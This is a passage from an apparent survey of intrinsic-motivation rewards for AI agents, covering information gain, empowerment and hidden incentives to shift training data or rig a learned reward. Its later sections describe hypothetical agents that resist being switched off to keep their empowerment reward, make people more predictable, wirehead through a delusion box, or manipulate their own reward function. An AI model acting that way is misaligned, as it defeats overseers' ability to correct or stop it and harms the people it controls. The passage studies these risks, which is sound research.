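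The proof covers only this example, in which the agent keeps observing the world because it is partly random. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. The designer also has to describe the goal so that it matches the right part of a model the agent hasn't learned yet, and the match may change if the agent keeps learning. A later summary, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that an inaccurate model causes simpler disasters than self-delusion, such as a person shooting himself while trying to dry his hair because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

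### Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent works with deterministic environments, where every surprising observation rules out some possible environment. In a random environment, an observation can surprise the agent without teaching it anything. Two later versions of the agent differ in how they handle such observations.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that explores its world without a teacher or an external reward. Leike and Hutter call the version based on Shannon entropy the entropy-seeking agent. It chooses actions that make its future observations as hard to predict as possible. If $x$ stands for a possible sequence of observations up to a fixed future time, the value of a plan is

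$$V_H = -\sum_x \xi(x \mid h)\,\log_2 \xi(x \mid h)$$

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the information-seeking agent. The value of its plan is

$$V_I = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h) \sum_x \nu(x \mid h)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(x \mid h)}{\xi(x \mid h)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the fraction $\nu(x \mid h)/\xi(x \mid h)$ equals $w_\nu(hx)/w_\nu(h)$, the new weight of the environment divided by its old weight. $V_I$ is therefore the expected information gain, the divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observations. Expanding the logarithm also gives

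$$V_H = V_I + \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,H(\nu)$$

where $H(\nu)$ is the entropy that the observations would have for someone who already knew that $\nu$ was the true environment. This last term is pure noise, and only the entropy-seeking agent values it.

When tossing a coin it knows to be fair, the entropy-seeking agent gets 1 bit from every toss, forever, while the information-seeking agent gets nothing. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, both agents get 1 bit from the first toss and nothing afterwards.

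The table shows the expected totals of the two values, in bits, for a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed.

| Tosses | Entropy-seeking total | Of which noise | Information-seeking total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 5.00 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 51.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |

The only thing to learn is which coin it is, which is 1 bit of information. The information-seeking agent has nearly all of it after ten tosses and then loses interest, while the entropy-seeking agent expects another half bit from every further toss. Better learning can't fix this noisy-TV problem, because the entropy-seeking agent has it even with perfect beliefs and unlimited computing power.

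The difference also matters for the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's box runs a program that the agent has chosen, so it can hide or rearrange an observation but can't add anything new. If the box also generated random numbers, the entropy-seeking agent would have a reason to keep watching them, but the information-seeking agent would not, because processing an observation never adds information about the world.

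### Why an agent can't farm information gain

An information-seeking agent can't plan to earn more than a fixed total, whatever it does. Let $H(w_t)$ be the entropy of its beliefs after $t$ steps, which measures how unsure it is about which environment it is in. Before each observation, the average of its possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks they are, equals its current belief. The expected gain from the next observation is therefore the expected fall in uncertainty:

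$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_{t+1}] = \mathbb{E}[H(w_t)] - \mathbb{E}[H(w_{t+1})]$$

When these gains are added up over $T$ steps, all the terms in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\text{gain}_t] = H(w_0) - \mathbb{E}[H(w_T)] \;\le\; H(w_0)$$

The left side is the information that the whole history is expected to provide about the environment. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. An agent that starts out considering eight environments equally likely can expect to gain at most 3 bits over its lifetime. A better order of actions can provide this information sooner but can't raise the limit.

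This limit applies to expected gains, and an individual run can exceed it. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two environments, a misleading observation raises its probability for the wrong one to 90%, and the next observation returns it to even odds. The two gains are 0.53 and 0.74 bits, a total of 1.27, although there was only 1 bit to learn and the agent has ended up where it started. The agent can't plan to exploit this because it doesn't expect its evidence to be misleading.

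The limit is finite only if the prior has finite entropy. Orseau and colleagues define their agent for any countable list of environments and any prior over it, but focus on a prior based on AIXI's. Its entropy is infinite if the weights are exactly $2^{-K(\nu)}$, because the list contains so many complicated environments, each with a tiny weight, but finite if they are proportional to $2^{-2K(\nu)}$. A finite planning horizon also solves the problem, since a fixed number of observations can carry only a limited amount of information.

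A related limit holds even when the entropy is infinite. If the true environment $\mu$ has prior weight $w_\mu$, the agent's overall prediction always satisfies $\xi(h) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(h)$, and therefore

$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The left side is the agent's total surprise minus the total surprise of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. If the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$, this excess is at most 100 bits, however long the agent runs. The limit is finite for every environment on the list, but its average under the prior is the prior's entropy, which may be infinite.

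### How well the ideal agents explore

An ordinary Bayesian agent learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeking agent does learn this. They also show that it doesn't treat noise as information. The results of toy experiments matched the theory's predictions.

Leike and Hutter report that both knowledge-seeking agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, meaning that the value of each agent's behavior, by its own standard, approaches the best achievable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that these agents have an easier task than AIXI because they never have to weigh exploring against collecting reward.

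An agent that also seeks reward can explore the way knowledge-seeking agents do. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp checks how much information it could gain within its planning horizon. If that amount is above a threshold, it seeks information for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it pursues reward for one step and checks again. The threshold falls over time, and so does the share of steps spent exploring. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its average shortfall from the best possible reward goes to zero, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. An ordinary discount factor such as 0.99 meets this condition.

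These results depend on details of how the agent assigns probabilities. Some programs stop without producing any output, so AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter give a counterexample with two equally likely environments in which this misleads an entropy-seeking agent. Action $\alpha$ has a 0.1 probability of producing an output, which is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other; otherwise, the environment ends. Action $\beta$ produces a 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments.

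| | Action $\alpha$ | Action $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output show which environment it is? | Yes | No |
| Value with the original probabilities | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Value after rescaling them to add up to 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

With the original probabilities, the agent chooses $\beta$, from which it can learn nothing. The missing probability makes the output 0 look surprising, although no other output is possible. Rescaling the probabilities solves the problem, and both of Leike and Hutter's definitions include this step.

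### Bad priors and deadly experiments

Even an agent with unlimited computing power depends on its initial beliefs. According to Aslanides, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, showed that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose an agent can stay behind door A, which gives a reward of 0.1 at every step, or open door B. It is 99.9% sure that door B leads to a place with no reward and no way out, and assigns the remaining 0.1% to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. The expected reward from door B is only 0.001 per step, so the agent never opens it and can't find out if its belief is wrong.

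An information-seeking agent would eventually open door B, because once it knows everything about door A, only door B still offers any expected information (0.011 bits). Opening it corrects the agent's belief if that belief was mistaken, but traps the agent if the belief was right.

Any agent that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must keep testing actions that might destroy it. Suppose a button has done nothing useful so far. Some computable environment always matches the agent's whole history and would give a large and lasting reward for pressing the button tomorrow. An agent that stops testing the button would fail in that environment, so the guarantee requires it to keep testing. But the same history may also match an environment in which the next press destroys the agent, and the agent can't tell which of the two it is in.

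It is hard to escape this by testing less and less often. Suppose pressing the button is fatal, and from day 2 onwards the agent presses it with probability $1/n$ on day $n$. It survives to the end of day $N$ with probability $1/N$, which is 1% for 100 days, and it is certain to die eventually. If it uses $1/n^2$ instead, it has a 50% chance of living forever. But if the button were harmless and became useful after day 100, an agent on this second schedule would have only about a 1% chance of ever finding out.

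Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, because there is little to learn in a trap. But this helps only to the extent that the agent can recognise a trap in advance. An agent can also be too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that temporarily deletes the agent's code whenever it takes a certain action. An agent whose only goal is survival will eventually stop taking that action for good, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

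It is safer to have a mentor who knows the environment do some of the exploring, with a probability that depends on how much information the agent expects to gain. The agent can then aim to do about as well as the mentor without trying everything itself, but it is no longer guaranteed to become optimal in every environment.

### What approximate beliefs lose

No computer can run any of these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that policies arbitrarily close to the best knowledge-seeking policy are "limit computable", which means an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but there is no general way to determine when it has settled. Planning also takes a lot of computation. With four actions and two possible observations, there are about a billion possible futures ten steps ahead. Aslanides's demonstrations use far smaller lists of environments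 and sample possible futures instead of checking them all.

A shorter list can bring the noisy-TV problem back. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time, but the real coin is fair. Each head moves its belief towards the first possibility, and each tail moves it back by the same factor. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent is back at even odds and expects to gain 0.12 bits from the next toss. With a fair coin, this happens infinitely often, so the agent collects an unlimited amount of "information" without ever learning anything true about the coin, even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. The 1-bit entropy of its prior doesn't limit the total, because that limit assumes that the real coin is on the list.

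Forgetting breaks the limit in another way. An agent earns 1 bit by learning that a coin has two heads. If its neural network forgets this while training on something else, the agent will earn the same bit again from the next toss. The proof requires the agent's current belief to equal the average of its possible later beliefs, and a network that forgets doesn't satisfy this. An agent that could predict its own forgetting would have a reason to seek out experiences that cause it.

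Practical curiosity methods replace exact information gain with proxies such as disagreement within an ensemble, so they have the same aim as the information-seeking agent but lack its guarantees. The argument that a delusion box can't increase information gain holds only if the agent's beliefs are exact. If a network estimates the gain, an agent that controls its inputs can look for inputs that produce a high estimate, even if they contain no information about the world.

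## Empowerment as a reward

An information-seeking agent loses interest in its environment once it knows how everything there works. An agent rewarded for empowerment seeks control instead, which it can still have when there is nothing left to learn. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, in which the agent sends a message by choosing its actions and receives it by observing what happens later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest number of bits the agent could send. For a single action, it is

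$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A; S'\mid s) = \max_{p(a\mid s)}\big[H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A, s)\big]$$

where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the state that follows it, $I$ is the information they share, and $H$ is entropy. The first entropy is high when the agent's actions lead to many different states. The second is high when the result remains uncertain even to someone who knows which action the agent took. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the formula as measuring both the variety of outcomes an agent can reach and its control over them.

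If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out. Suppose a robot on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The table compares several positions for the robot, and two televisions.

| Situation | Outcomes the robot can choose between | Empowerment |
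|---|---|---|
| Open cell | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Cell where the robot slides at random, whatever it does | None | 0 |
| Television showing static | None | 0 |
| Television with a remote control and 30 working channel buttons | 30 | 4.91 bits |

In the corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it is, just as staying does. If the robot chose all five actions equally often, it would stay put 60% of the time, and its actions would carry only 1.37 bits. It reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by choosing actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely, which is why the formula takes the maximum over action distributions.

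An empowerment-seeking agent gets no reward from television static. A button that switches to a random channel gives it at most 1 bit, because the agent controls only whether the channel changes. But a working remote control gives it more than twice as much reward as the open cell, so the agent may still spend its time in front of the television.

Empowerment measured one step ahead can miss control that takes several actions. In Belikov's example, the environment shows nothing after the agent's first action and, after the second, shows whether the two were different. Neither action has a visible effect by itself, but together they determine the result, so empowerment over the two actions is 1 bit. Researchers therefore often measure empowerment over a sequence of actions. On an open grid, ten moves can take the robot to any of 221 cells, so its empowerment is 7.79 bits.

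### Estimating control from experience

The formula requires the probability of every next state after every action. If the agent has these in a table, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the best distribution over actions. Usually, though, the agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect the world. There are also too many action sequences to check one by one. Five actions give almost 10 million ten-step sequences.

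Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende proposed a cheaper estimate in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). It uses a decoder, a network $q$ that receives the states before and after and estimates what the agent did in between. In the one-step version that Belikov derives, the bound is

$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a\mid s,s')}{p(a\mid s)}\right]$$

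The fraction compares the decoder's probability for the agent's actual action, given the result, with the probability of that action beforehand. If an action had a probability of 0.2 and the decoder gives it 0.9, it contributes 2.17 bits. The two sides of the inequality differ by the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the correct ones, so they are equal when the decoder is perfect. ICM trains a similar network, its inverse model, but only to shape its features, whereas here the decoder's success provides the reward.

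Empowerment also requires the best distribution over actions. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the 2015 method finds it. For a fixed decoder, the best distribution weights each action sequence by how well the decoder can recover it, and the logarithm of the sum of these weights is the estimate of empowerment. In the corner, a good decoder can't distinguish staying from the two blocked moves, so these three actions get a weight of 1/3 each, and the other two moves get a weight of 1 each. The sum is 3, so the estimate is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, which equals the true empowerment. With long sequences, the sum has too many terms to compute, so the method trains another network to approximate it.

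On fresh experience, decoder errors can only lower the average estimate, so a poor decoder makes the agent seem to have less control than it does. For example, if the decoder gave each action in the open cell a probability of 1/5 regardless of the result, the estimate would be zero. Errors in a model that predicts the next state can also raise the estimate. If the model had learned five distinct outcomes for the cell where the robot slides at random, the estimate would be 2.32 bits, even though the robot has no control there. Kobayashi (2026) notes in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* that modelling errors may even make an agent prefer states where its own actions increase uncertainty.

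Continuous movements can make empowerment infinite. If a robot could position its arm with unlimited precision and measure the position exactly, it could encode a whole book in the decimal places of one movement. Belikov recommends limiting the range of actions and adding noise, so that differences smaller than the noise don't count.

### Control over things that don't matter

Even an exact calculation of empowerment treats all controllable outcomes alike. Belikov warns that an agent may fixate on a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to operate and responds predictably. An agent with a notebook could fill it with random symbols, since someone could later read which symbols it chose. Two agents could also keep each other's empowerment high by exchanging arbitrary messages with predictable replies.

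An empowerment reward also gives the agent a reason to use the delusion box. If empowerment depends on what the agent observes, a box that can show any of 1,024 pictures on command gives the agent 10 bits of empowerment at every step.

One remedy is to choose which variables empowerment covers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects parts of the future state, and measures the agent's influence on those parts alone. But with a limited sensor, empowerment can also leave out useful control. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't detect where the box is, so its ability to push adds nothing to its empowerment.

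Belikov doubts that a change to the agent's reward can solve the problem and proposes changing the environment instead. If every action uses energy and a low charge makes movements unreliable, an agent that stays at the switch will eventually lose control, so it has a reason to leave and recharge. However, it could still go back to the switch after every recharge.

### Staying in the comfort zone

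An agent also can't seek control in places it doesn't know about. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) studied this in a grid world where lava ended the episode and ice made the agent slip at random. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. In the first experiment, it knew its own position and learned a table of what its actions did. The researchers tested each reward in five runs of 10,000 steps.

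The agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed in its starting state, so it never died. An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid into the lava while learning about the ice. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided places it couldn't control as soon as it recognised them. The sum gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than either reward alone.

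In the second experiment, a DreamerV3 agent learned its representation from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the room where it started but still didn't get through the gap. Adding information gain helped, but less than in the first experiment.

Both rewards were approximate. The agent calculated empowerment for random actions instead of the best ones. Its version of information gain measured how much each observation changed its estimate of the current state. Random events keep changing that estimate, so this version brings back the noisy-TV problem. In an environment where walls moved at random, the agent with this reward kept observing the walls and rarely reached the goal.

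Mantiuk and colleagues then tested the agents on new layouts with an extrinsic reward. Empowerment prepared agents better for random environments, where they had to keep moving to stay in control. Novelty and information gain worked better for deterministic environments, where the empowerment agent had settled far from walls and lava. The combined rewards usually did at least as well as either component alone. These experiments used small grids, but an agent that prefers familiar, controllable places will collect poor data for a world model, which may be one reason competency rewards came last in Keller and colleagues' comparison.

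### Counting the skills available from a state

Ji and colleagues designed Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE) to maximise empowerment in larger environments. It measures empowerment over skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a policy with an extra input, a vector $z$ that stays the same while the skill runs. A classifier receives the state in which the skill began and a later state, and estimates which skill the agent was using. If an agent has eight equally likely skills and the classifier can always tell them apart, empowerment is at least $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If all eight lead to the same result, the estimate is zero.

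SEE trains two policies. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier can identify the skill:

$$r = \log \frac{q(z\mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which the skill began, $s_+$ is a later state, $q$ is the classifier's probability, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that skill. The second policy learns to reach states that are good starting points for skills. Its reward is the average predicted score of eight randomly drawn skills, each starting from the current state. In every episode, the second policy acts for 100 steps and then a randomly drawn skill takes over. A state's true empowerment doesn't change, but this estimate changes as the agent learns new skills, so the second policy's reward is non-stationary.

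Ji and colleagues tested SEE in three environments: a closed arena with a simulated four-legged "ant" and a ball, BuilderBench with a robot gripper and three cubes, and Craftax Classic, a fast version of the game Crafter. They restricted which variables the classifier could use but gave the policies full observations.

| Environment | Variables that counted | Where the second policy went | What the skills did |
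|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joint angles | Centre of the arena | Spread out in different directions |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | To the ball | Kicked the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the cubes | Behind the cubes, where it stayed | Knocked the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax Classic | The agent's inventory | Gathered materials and built a crafting table | Mined, built and made tools |

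The restriction was meant to stop the agent from gaining empowerment over controllable but meaningless variables. In Craftax, Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst, because an agent could otherwise show its control by, for example, deliberately lowering its own health. The first two rows show how much this choice matters. In the same arena, the ant could gain empowerment without touching the ball until the researchers counted only the ball's position.

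The baselines were Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method and LatentGCE, a 2020 method that models the effect of actions as a noisy linear channel, whose capacity has an exact formula. In Ant, agents trained with either baseline barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither agent reliably approached the ball, and the LatentGCE agent sometimes kicked it into a corner, where it had less room to move. In BuilderBench, the agents disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them. SEE was clearly better in these tests, but neither baseline had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions. They also limited Mohamed and Rezende's method to sequences of 30 actions because its training was unstable.

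In Craftax, SEE unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps. According to Ji and colleagues, the best earlier result for intrinsic exploration was about 5.5 achievements. However, many achievements involve collecting or making items that appear in the inventory, so the choice of variables gave the agent a strong hint about what matters in the game.

Early in training, some agents built a "house" out of plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. This fits the theory, because a dead agent has no control and walls help it stay alive. The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. An agent trained only to survive learned to protect itself but not to do the more complex crafting. The house-building examples are selected episodes, so they show that the reward can produce this behaviour but not how often.

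Ji and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Separate episodes for the two policies | The second policy no longer reliably reached the arena's centre or the cubes |
| A more flexible classifier | In AntSoccer, the skills covered 280 parts of the arena instead of 539 and barely moved the ball |
| Classifier trained only from the states where skills began | Worse in Ant, where it overfitted to tiny changes, but better overall in Craftax |
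| Skill reward without its normalising term | More than 9 achievements in Craftax, but the values no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment |

A high estimate therefore didn't guarantee useful control. In Ant, the more flexible classifier produced higher estimates than the standard one, but the ant explored less. In Craftax, the estimates from a classifier trained from any point along a skill collapsed, but the agent still unlocked many achievements. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills can't reduce the information the skills carry, but the proof assumes a perfect classifier. In the robot tasks, they added noise to the classifier's inputs so that it couldn't identify skills from movements too small to matter.

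### Competence and power-seeking

Ji and colleagues describe their second policy as gathering power and the skills as using it. In Crafter, gathering wood and staying alive look like ordinary competence. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) also view empowerment in people favourably. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, they argue that an accurate causal model increases an agent's empowerment, and that seeking empowerment helps the agent find causal relationships. An infant who discovers that moving a stick also moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to reach a toy.

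Safety researchers worry about the same kind of behaviour in a capable machine. The usual argument, made by Alexander Turner and colleagues among others, is that an agent may seek resources and continued operation because they help with many goals, even if its designer never rewarded them. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power for its own sake. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent interested only in that reward has no preference between them, but an empowerment-seeking agent chooses the one where it has more control. They add that even an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity could seek power in this way.

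Their formal argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of the universal Bayesian agent that learns to predict its own actions. One term in its objective measures how far its policy is from the best one, and Hayashi and Takahashi show that this term can serve as the gap in the variational bound. They conclude that the agent maximises empowerment because the gap closes as it learns, but closing the gap only makes the estimate accurate. A robot in a corner with a perfect decoder still has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, and closing the gap does not make it move to the open cell. The paper has no experiments, so the broader claim that universal agents seek power intrinsically remains unproven.

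The case is much stronger for an agent whose reward is empowerment itself. Suppose it expects 2 bits per step and has a discount factor of 0.99. It would lose a return of 200 if it were switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it has no other goal. Belikov notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high when the agents around it are regular or submissive, and expects that agents maximising their own empowerment may compete with or dominate one another. A household robot with this reward could gain by making the people around it easier to predict.

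The experiments with SEE can't show whether an agent would do this, because nobody else needed the wood and nobody tried to switch the agent off. But both readings follow from the same formula, which counts the agent's options and has no term for any harm the agent's control does to others.

### Maximising a person's empowerment instead

A designer could instead reward a machine for increasing a person's empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment, for a person who shares an environment with a robot, as how much information the person's actions could carry into the future. The definition treats the robot's behaviour as part of the environment and lets the person respond to each new state. Over $T$ steps with $|\mathcal{A}_h|$ possible actions, empowerment is at most $T\log_2|\mathcal{A}_h|$,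 or 6.97 bits for three steps and five actions.

Suppose a crate blocks one of a person's five moves. She can bring about four different outcomes, so her empowerment for a single step is 2 bits. A robot that removes the crate raises this to 2.32 bits, while a robot that moved at random and got in her way would lower it. If the robot reliably obeys 32 different commands, those commands alone give her 5 bits. This objective is attractive because the robot can help her without knowing what she wants.

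That is also its main weakness, because the definition contains no variable for the person's goals. A robot that can turn a lamp 32 different colours on command scores as well as one that can do 32 useful jobs. The calculation also assumes that the person uses her actions in whatever way carries the most information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge* says explicitly that this is a way of scoring the state, not a model of what the person will do. The robot could therefore get credit for options that she never uses or doesn't know about.

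People sometimes want to give up options. If someone wants to sell her car, a robot that maximises her empowerment has a reason to obstruct the sale, because without the car she can get to fewer places. With two people, the robot also has to decide whose empowerment counts, because giving one of them sole control of the heating takes it away from the other.

The robot also has to estimate the person's control from a learned model, which can be wrong about her actions in the same ways it can be wrong about the robot's own. If the model wrongly predicts that she can open a locked door, the robot will earn reward for leaving her in front of it.

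## Experiments on hidden incentives to change one's own training data

A curious agent collects the data that train its world model, and the model's prediction errors determine the agent's reward. The agent could therefore get more reward by finding things the model already predicts badly, or by choosing training data that keep the model bad at predicting. If training reinforced the second strategy, the agent would learn to keep its own world model from improving.

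Researchers have mostly studied incentives to change one's own training data outside curiosity. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with learners whose scoring rule never changes but whose outputs affect the data they see later. This effect is the auto-induced distributional shift of the title. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can do better by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Such shifts are sometimes desirable, as when a collision warning system changes its own future data by preventing crashes.

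### Present, hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call the incentive revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not.

The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. But if training adjusts each prediction based only on its immediate error, it doesn't link today's headline to next month's readership, so the incentive stays hidden. Changing the training algorithm can reveal the incentive, even if the score stays the same.

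In a complicated task, a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive just because the task is hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough to rule this out. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the agent's reward.

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
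| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the reward on the current step but subtracts 1 from the reward on the next. An agent that always defects receives −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates receives 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current step's reward. It passes the test if it defects, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

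The other test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both with a mean of zero. If the learner doesn't influence the targets, its best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.25.

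### How an outer loop revealed the incentive

Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second training process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, PBT replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the loss stayed the same, but large populations often failed.

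Each learner's own training can't connect cooperation with the next step's reward. Population-based training (PBT) compares learners after several steps, when those that have been cooperating have higher rewards, and copies the more successful ones. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports this explanation.

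PBT also revealed the incentive when its intervals were a single step long, so a longer time scale can't be the only cause. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards even if the learning algorithm doesn't look ahead. To test this, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning without an outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, Q-learning keeps an average of the immediate rewards for each action, and the agent usually takes the action with the higher average.

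In 10 of 30 runs, this agent mostly cooperated. It had mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look as good as defecting, although defecting would have earned 0.5 more on any given step. This happened only when the researchers chose the starting state and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Still, the result means that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the future.

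### Recommending news

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article increased that reader type's interest in similar articles. Readers used the service more if the top article interested them. The researchers trained twenty recommenders to predict clicks, either separately or with population-based training (PBT), which selected the most accurate ones.

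Recommenders trained with PBT gained accuracy faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without PBT, while below 60% they caused less. Krueger and colleagues think only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive.

In the simulation, recommendations change readers by design, and the audience usually became a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The experiment is therefore evidence that an outer loop can speed up such a shift, but not that real recommenders cause one.

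The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the situation of whichever learner comes next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary learners, though small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the shift. The copies become less alike as their readers change, so a recommender that moves to another copy has a different audience and may need to make different predictions.

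### Learning which reward to pursue

In these tests, the learner can change its data but not its scoring rule. An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can also change the rule. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call such a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it will learn on average. They call it uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so the agent's actions affect only what it learns about those facts.

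In their example, an agent on a small grid can collect money or a stethoscope. A "banker" reward function gives 10 for money and nothing for the stethoscope, while a "doctor" one gives 1 for the stethoscope and nothing for money. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent learns which function applies by asking one of its two parents, and until it asks, its reward is an equal mixture of the two functions. In one version, both parents would always say "doctor".

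| Plan | Reward the agent counts | Reward under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the father, then get the stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Go straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |

After training, the agent went straight to the money without asking, because it had learned how asking would affect its reward. Unlike the delusion box, which lets an agent choose what it sees, a riggable process lets it choose what it is rewarded for.

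A riggable process can also make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that, in a simpler version without the grid, asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both functions. The agent still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father, even though asking the father would give a higher reward under either function taken separately.

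An agent can have an incentive to manipulate its reward even when its actions don't change the average outcome. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides which colour a chess-playing agent plays, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for the two colours, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a 50% chance of applying, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent has a good reason to make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

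One proposed remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour has a reason to write its own. It no longer has that reason if it is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned it on. This remedy doesn't transfer well to curiosity. The agent couldn't influence a predictor trained on a default policy's data, but the bonus from that predictor also wouldn't fall as the agent learned.

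### Rewards that the AI can influence

Armstrong and colleagues' agent applies its final reward function to its whole history. A curious agent instead gets a bonus at each step from its current predictor. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reward of this step-by-step kind in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, though in their case a person's preferences change.

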